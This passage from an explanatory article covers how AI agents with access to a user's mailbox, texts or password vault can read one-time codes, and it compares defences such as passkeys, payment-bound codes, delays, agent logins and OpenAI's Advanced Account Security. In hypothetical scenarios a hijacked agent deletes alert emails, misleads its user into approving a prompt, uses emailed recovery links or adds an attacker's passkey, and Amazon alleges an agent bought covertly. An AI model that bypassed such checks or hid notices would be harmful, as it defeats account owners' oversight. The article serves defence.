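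3. **Mark every account whose codes or resets go somewhere the agent can read.** Then check what those accounts open in turn, starting with the mailbox and the vault, which usually lead to the most others. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, calls email particularly dangerous for that reason.

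4. **For each marked account, move the codes, move the agent or accept the access.** Moving the codes means sending them to a phone that doesn't copy its texts to the agent's computer, keeping the TOTP key only on the phone, or registering a second email address that the agent can't open. Some services also offer passkeys, which leave no code to read. Moving the agent means disconnecting the mailbox and giving the agent an address of its own.

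5. **Remove what the agent has left over.** The user should log out of old webmail sessions, delete forwarding rules that no longer have a purpose and replace any TOTP key that the agent has seen.

6. **Test the result.** The user can ask one of the important services for a code and look in each place the agent can read. If the code turns up in one of them, there is a route missing from the list.

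For a hypothetical user whose agent reads the mailbox and works on a laptop, the result might look like this:

| Account | Login codes | Recovery | Can the agent read them? | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Text | Text | Yes, because the laptop shows the phone's texts | Stops copying texts to the laptop |
| Vault | None by email | Emailed link | Yes, the link | Changes the recovery address to a second mailbox |
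| Employer | TOTP, key in the vault | IT help desk | Yes, if it can open the vault | Moves the key to the phone |
| Grocery shop | Email | Email | Yes | Leaves it, because the agent shops there |

The choice in step 4 depends mostly on what the agent is for. If 40 services send codes to one mailbox, disconnecting the agent once is easier than changing the registered address 40 times. A user who only wants help with shopping should probably move the agent. A user who connected it to manage their mail would lose that help by moving it, but can still move the codes for the five or six accounts where a break-in would do the most harm.

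A second mailbox helps only if it doesn't forward to the first one or use it as a recovery address, and if its password isn't in a vault the agent can open. Before moving codes to a phone, the user should set up another way to recover the accounts, because losing the phone could otherwise lock the user out.

Old forwarding rules are worth checking even if the user never made any for an agent. TechRadar's *Experts reveal how hackers are trying to hijack your inbox* covers research by the security company Proofpoint on mailboxes that attackers broke into in late 2025. About 10% had at least one malicious rule, in some cases created within five seconds of the break-in. Such rules can forward login codes, and they keep working after the owner changes the password, as does a rule the user made for an agent they no longer use.

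Administrators have some controls that individual users lack. On 1Password's business accounts, they can decide whether team members may let agents fill in logins. Those who run a service can also send its login codes and password resets through different channels. AWS explains that if an application using Amazon Cognito, its login service, emails login codes, it must use another channel, such as SMS, for account recovery. An agent with access only to the mailbox could then read the login code but couldn't reset the password.

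## Checks that do not depend on a readable code

A user can move important codes out of an agent's reach, but a shop can't tell whether a customer has done so or has connected a mailbox to an agent or copies texts to a laptop that the agent operates. According to Finextra's *Mastercard Verifiable Intent vs Visa Trusted Agent Protocol*, merchants lose the assurance that "the customer was here" when software does the shopping. To get that assurance back, a service needs a check that works no matter what the agent can read.

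A service can judge any check by asking whether software that controls the user's browser and mailbox could pass it without the user's help. Such software could pass a check that uses an emailed code, but whether it could pass one that uses a texted code depends on the customer.

Puzzles meant to tell people from programs are no longer a safe substitute for one-time codes. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* describes a video of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a game built on such puzzles. The video came from an OpenAI employee, so it isn't an independent test, and Dot reportedly still leaves some image puzzles to its user. But relying on puzzles assumes that agents won't get better at solving them.

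### Five alternatives

A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature. When the user registers, a device or password manager creates two linked keys, gives the public one to the service and keeps the private one. Each login then works as follows:

1. The service sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The device confirms that the web address is the one the passkey belongs to, and asks for a fingerprint or PIN.
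3. The device signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key.

No message arrives in an inbox, and the user has no digits to read out to a phisher.

With number matching, the login page displays a number and the user types it into an app on a separate phone. A bank can tie a code to one payment, so the code stops working if anyone changes the amount or the payee. A service can delay a change for a day or two and notify the owner through several channels. It can also give the agent its own login, with fewer rights than the owner.

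| Check | Can the software pass alone? | What a pass establishes | When it fails | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with fingerprint or PIN | No, if a person must unlock or touch a device | Someone who can use the passkey approved a login to this site | The agent can operate the password manager that holds the passkey | Registering devices, and a risk of lockout |
| Number matching on a separate phone | No | Someone with the phone took part | The agent can operate the phone, or the user types any number the agent passes on | Keeping the phone at hand, and an interruption each time |
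| Code tied to an amount and payee | Yes, if it can read the code | The bank issued the code for this payment | The agent reads the code, or the user ignores the details | Checking the details each time |
| Delay with notices | Yes, if nobody objects | Nobody objected in time | The owner misses the notices, or the agent deletes them | Waiting |
| Separate login for the agent | Yes, by design | The request came through a login the owner set up for an agent | The rights are too broad, or the agent uses the owner's login instead | Setting up the login and choosing limits |

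#### Passkeys

Whether an agent can use a passkey depends on where the user keeps it. A hardware security key typically needs a touch, which software can request but can't supply. If the passkey is in a password manager, software alone can sign the challenge. When the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced its work on agents, the password manager company Dashlane said it had been building "secure passkey use by agents". Such security may keep an outsider from stealing the passkey, but the check fails the test if the agent can get the challenge signed without a person.

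The service may not be able to tell these cases apart. The response includes a marker for whether the user passed a fingerprint or PIN check, but the software holding the passkey sets it. Services can ask for proof of the device's make, but many passkeys that sync between devices can't provide it.

In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face checks, says that with only a passkey "you have no way of knowing" whether the human or the agent authorised an action. He is right about passkeys that an agent can operate, but his claim is too broad because some keys need a person's touch. iProov has released software that asks for a live face to approve a specific action. This could be evidence that the person was present and intended the action, but customers need a camera and must be willing to let a company scan their face.

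Even a passkey that requires a touch usually shows only that the user approved a login. The prompt names the site but not the action, so a request to change the delivery address may look the same as a request to log in.

#### Phone prompts and payment codes

Number matching involves a person, but that person may not be looking at the login page. Suppose an agent reaches a login while its user is in a meeting and sends the message "Please enter 47 on your phone". When the user enters 47, the service has good evidence that someone with the phone took part. But the user knows only what the agent wrote, which may be false if an outsider controls the agent.

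The service can fix much of this by writing the prompt itself. A prompt such as "Change your delivery address to 14 Mill Lane?" lets the user see the specific change and refuse it, as long as the agent doesn't also control the phone.

Tying a code to a specific payment limits what a thief can do with the code, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent that can read codes. A code for £80 to the plumber can't authorise £800 to someone else, so an attacker gains little by stealing it. But if a hijacked agent sets up the £800 payment itself, the bank issues a valid code for £800, and an agent that can read the code can enter it.

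#### Delays

A delay doesn't require the agent to supply anything. It relies on the owner seeing a notice and objecting. Suppose, hypothetically, that an owner has a 60% chance of noticing each notice before the delay ends, and that the service sends one by email, one by text and one through its app. If the chances are independent, then:

```
P(owner notices at least one) = 1 − 0.4^3 = 0.936, or about 94%
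```

If the agent deletes the email, the chance falls to 84%, or to zero if email was the only channel. An agent with read-only access can't delete anything, but a user who has handed their mail to an agent may not read much of it. Delays suit rare changes, such as a new recovery address, but not grocery orders.

### A login for the agent

An agent with its own login doesn't have to impersonate the customer. That login is meant for software, so the protection comes from limits on what the agent can do with it. A limit of $100 per purchase would still let a hijacked agent place twenty orders, so a limit on total spending protects better.

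Of the plans by companies discussed here, Walmart's comes closest to a different check for an identified agent. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" on 21 October and planned to launch them within a month. Customers register each agent as a separate profile in their account. They can approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. According to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, Walmart will also bar agents from accessing payment card data and let customers revoke an agent's access at any time.

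Approval of each purchase would work much like a step-up check for agents, but its strength depends on how Walmart asks for it. If Walmart sent the request by email, an agent with access to the mailbox might be able to approve its own purchase.

Other companies mostly try to identify agents so they can refuse them. Amazon blocked Muse in September. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab don't let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. Wells Fargo chose instead to allow agents at the customer's own risk, under new terms effective 24 November. In Canada, TD, RBC and BMO have announced blocks too. BMO also tells clients never to share verification codes through AI agents, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow*.

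These banks don't oppose all access. Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents read balances but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Read-only access is a much better safeguard here than it is for a mailbox, because reading a balance doesn't let anyone spend it. *Kanadische Banken sperren KI-Agenten* (roughly, "Canadian banks block AI agents"), from the trade publication etailment, points out that the banks and Walmart disagree less than it seems. The banks object to agents that use the customer's password, which Walmart's design avoids.

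A ban works only if the company can recognise the agent. National Law Review says that a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer, but it also reports that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week. Schwab must therefore be able to recognise some agents, but its count excludes any it fails to recognise.

Bans also give agents' makers a reason to hide them. Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that its browser agent made purchases covertly. Meta says it is developing a signal called "Poppy" to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer. An accurate signal would help a service choose a suitable check, but Meta has little reason to send it to a site that will then block Muse. Walmart's approach rewards agents for identifying themselves.

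#### What the FIDO Alliance has published

A common standard would save each shop from inventing its own agent login. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced a working group on agent authentication, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Its public pages list aims but no finished specification.

FIDO Alliance's *Working Groups* describes a group whose mission is to extend existing standards, mainly those behind passkeys, to support "delegated credentials, intent-bound assertions, attestation and metadata". Presumably, a delegated credential would be a login that a user gives to an agent, and an intent-bound assertion would be a signed statement of what the user approved. The shop might then receive, instead of a six-digit code, proof that this customer allowed this agent to change the delivery address to 14 Mill Lane before five o'clock today.

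FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* adds that agents should be able to sign in without holding the user's raw credentials, and that users should be able to see and revoke what they have allowed. According to the page, the group is still "developing" the technical work. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says the alliance will also certify products, since a standard is only useful if companies implement it consistently.

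FIDO's payments group has more to start from, because Google has contributed a protocol for agents' payments and Mastercard a framework for recording what the user authorised. The group still has to develop both, and they wouldn't necessarily help with a password change.

US government work is also at an early stage. At FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the agency was looking for baseline requirements, including how to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish that someone has delegated a task. He also warned against "consent exhaustion". A service that needs a check now will have to build its own or use one made for people.

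### Recovery is another way in

Suppose the shop replaces its emailed code with a passkey. To help customers who lose their devices, it keeps a link labeled "Can't use your passkey? Email me a login link". An agent that can read the customer's email can't use the passkey, so it clicks that link and logs in through the email it receives.

The shop has made one route harder without closing the other. As in an access graph, a person or program needs to complete only one route, so the set of those who can get in is a union:

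```
who can get in = who can pass the login
               ∪ who can pass recovery
               ∪ who can persuade support staff
```

Suppose an outsider has a 0.1% chance in a year of getting through the passkey login and a 3% chance of getting through emailed recovery. If the two are independent, the total risk is about 3.1%. Making the passkey login ten times safer would lower that only to 3.0%, while closing emailed recovery would lower it to 0.1%. These figures are invented, but strengthening the login will barely reduce the total risk for any service whose recovery is much weaker than its login.

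Some attacks are easy to miss because they start inside the account. If the shop lets anyone who is logged in add a passkey, an outsider who controls the agent may be able to register his own. He can then log in without the agent, even after the user disconnects it. The shop should ask for an existing passkey before it adds another or changes the recovery address.

### OpenAI's accounts without emailed codes

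OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, describes an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts. Users who turn it on log in with passkeys or security keys, and OpenAI disables passwords, emailed and texted codes, and recovery by email or SMS. OpenAI wanted to stop attackers who had compromised someone's email or phone number, but the setting also prevents an agent that reads the mailbox from using emailed codes or email recovery to get into the account.

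The setting is meant for people at higher risk, such as journalists and dissidents. Since 1 June, OpenAI has also required it for individuals who use its most capable models for cybersecurity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, users need at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices. They also save single-use recovery keys. If someone enters a valid recovery key, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account.

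Suppose an agent controls the user's browser and mailbox, the user is logged out of ChatGPT, and an outsider wants the agent to get in. It has several routes to try:

- **An emailed code or reset link.** OpenAI no longer sends either.
- **OpenAI's support staff.** They can explain the options, but they can't reset the password, add a login method or remove the setting.
- **A passkey.** OpenAI allows software passkeys, so this works if the agent can operate the password manager that holds one.
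- **A recovery key.** This works after 48 hours if the user saved the keys in the mailbox or in a vault the agent can open.

Access to the mailbox is no longer enough to get into the account, unless the user has left a recovery key there or something that leads to a recovery key or passkey. This is a large improvement over an ordinary account. But OpenAI sends login alerts by email, so an agent that can delete mail may be able to hide them.

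An agent that is already logged in doesn't need any of these routes, which is one reason OpenAI also shortens sessions. It might also try to turn the setting off, which would bring back passwords, emailed codes and emailed recovery. According to the help page, users "may be asked" to complete a secure login first. If OpenAI always asks, the passkey protects the setting too; otherwise, a hijacked agent could sometimes reopen the email routes.

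#### The risk of lockout

The rules that keep the agent out also apply to the owner. Suppose a user registers a passkey stored only on a laptop and a security key that stays plugged into it, then saves the recovery keys on the same laptop. This setup appears to meet OpenAI's requirements, but if a thief takes the laptop, the user loses every way into the account. On an ordinary account, support staff could verify the user's identity and provide an emailed login. Here they can't, and OpenAI warns that the user may lose the account permanently.

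The user can avoid this by keeping a second security key at home and the recovery keys on paper. A passkey that syncs across devices also helps, but its safety depends on the account that syncs it, which may allow recovery by email.

OpenAI asks people to accept this trade-off only if they opt in or want access to its most capable cyber models. A shop that imposed it on every customer would lock some out each week, including many who had never used an agent.

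### The case for keeping codes

Nearly everyone who opens an online account can receive a code by email, and most people can receive one by text, without registering a device or learning anything new. Passkeys are spreading but still account for a minority of logins. Biometric Update's *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* reports Dashlane's analysis of millions of logins made through its password manager. Google had the highest share of passkey logins, but that share was only 28%, even though Google makes passkeys the default. GitHub had 23% and HubSpot 21%.

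Dashlane found that 57% of its users store at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the share among the general public is likely lower. Even among Dashlane's users, a service that accepted only passkeys would have to persuade 43% to set up their first one.

Codes also still stop remote attackers who have only a password. If a service drops codes before a customer has a passkey, only the password protects the account. Customers without agents would lose protection if a service dropped codes for everyone because some customers have agents.

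A service can use different checks for different actions. It could keep codes for logins from new devices but require a passkey, or a phone prompt that states the action, for changes that give someone lasting control, such as a new email address, passkey or payee. For customers with neither a passkey nor the app, it could delay these changes and send notices by email and text. Account recovery would need to be equally strict, or an agent that can read the mailbox could use it to avoid the stronger check.

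For a delivery address, the shop might reasonably keep the emailed code and accept that agents will sometimes enter it. A misdirected order costs the price of the goods, and a text to the customer's phone gives them a chance to stop the order before it ships.
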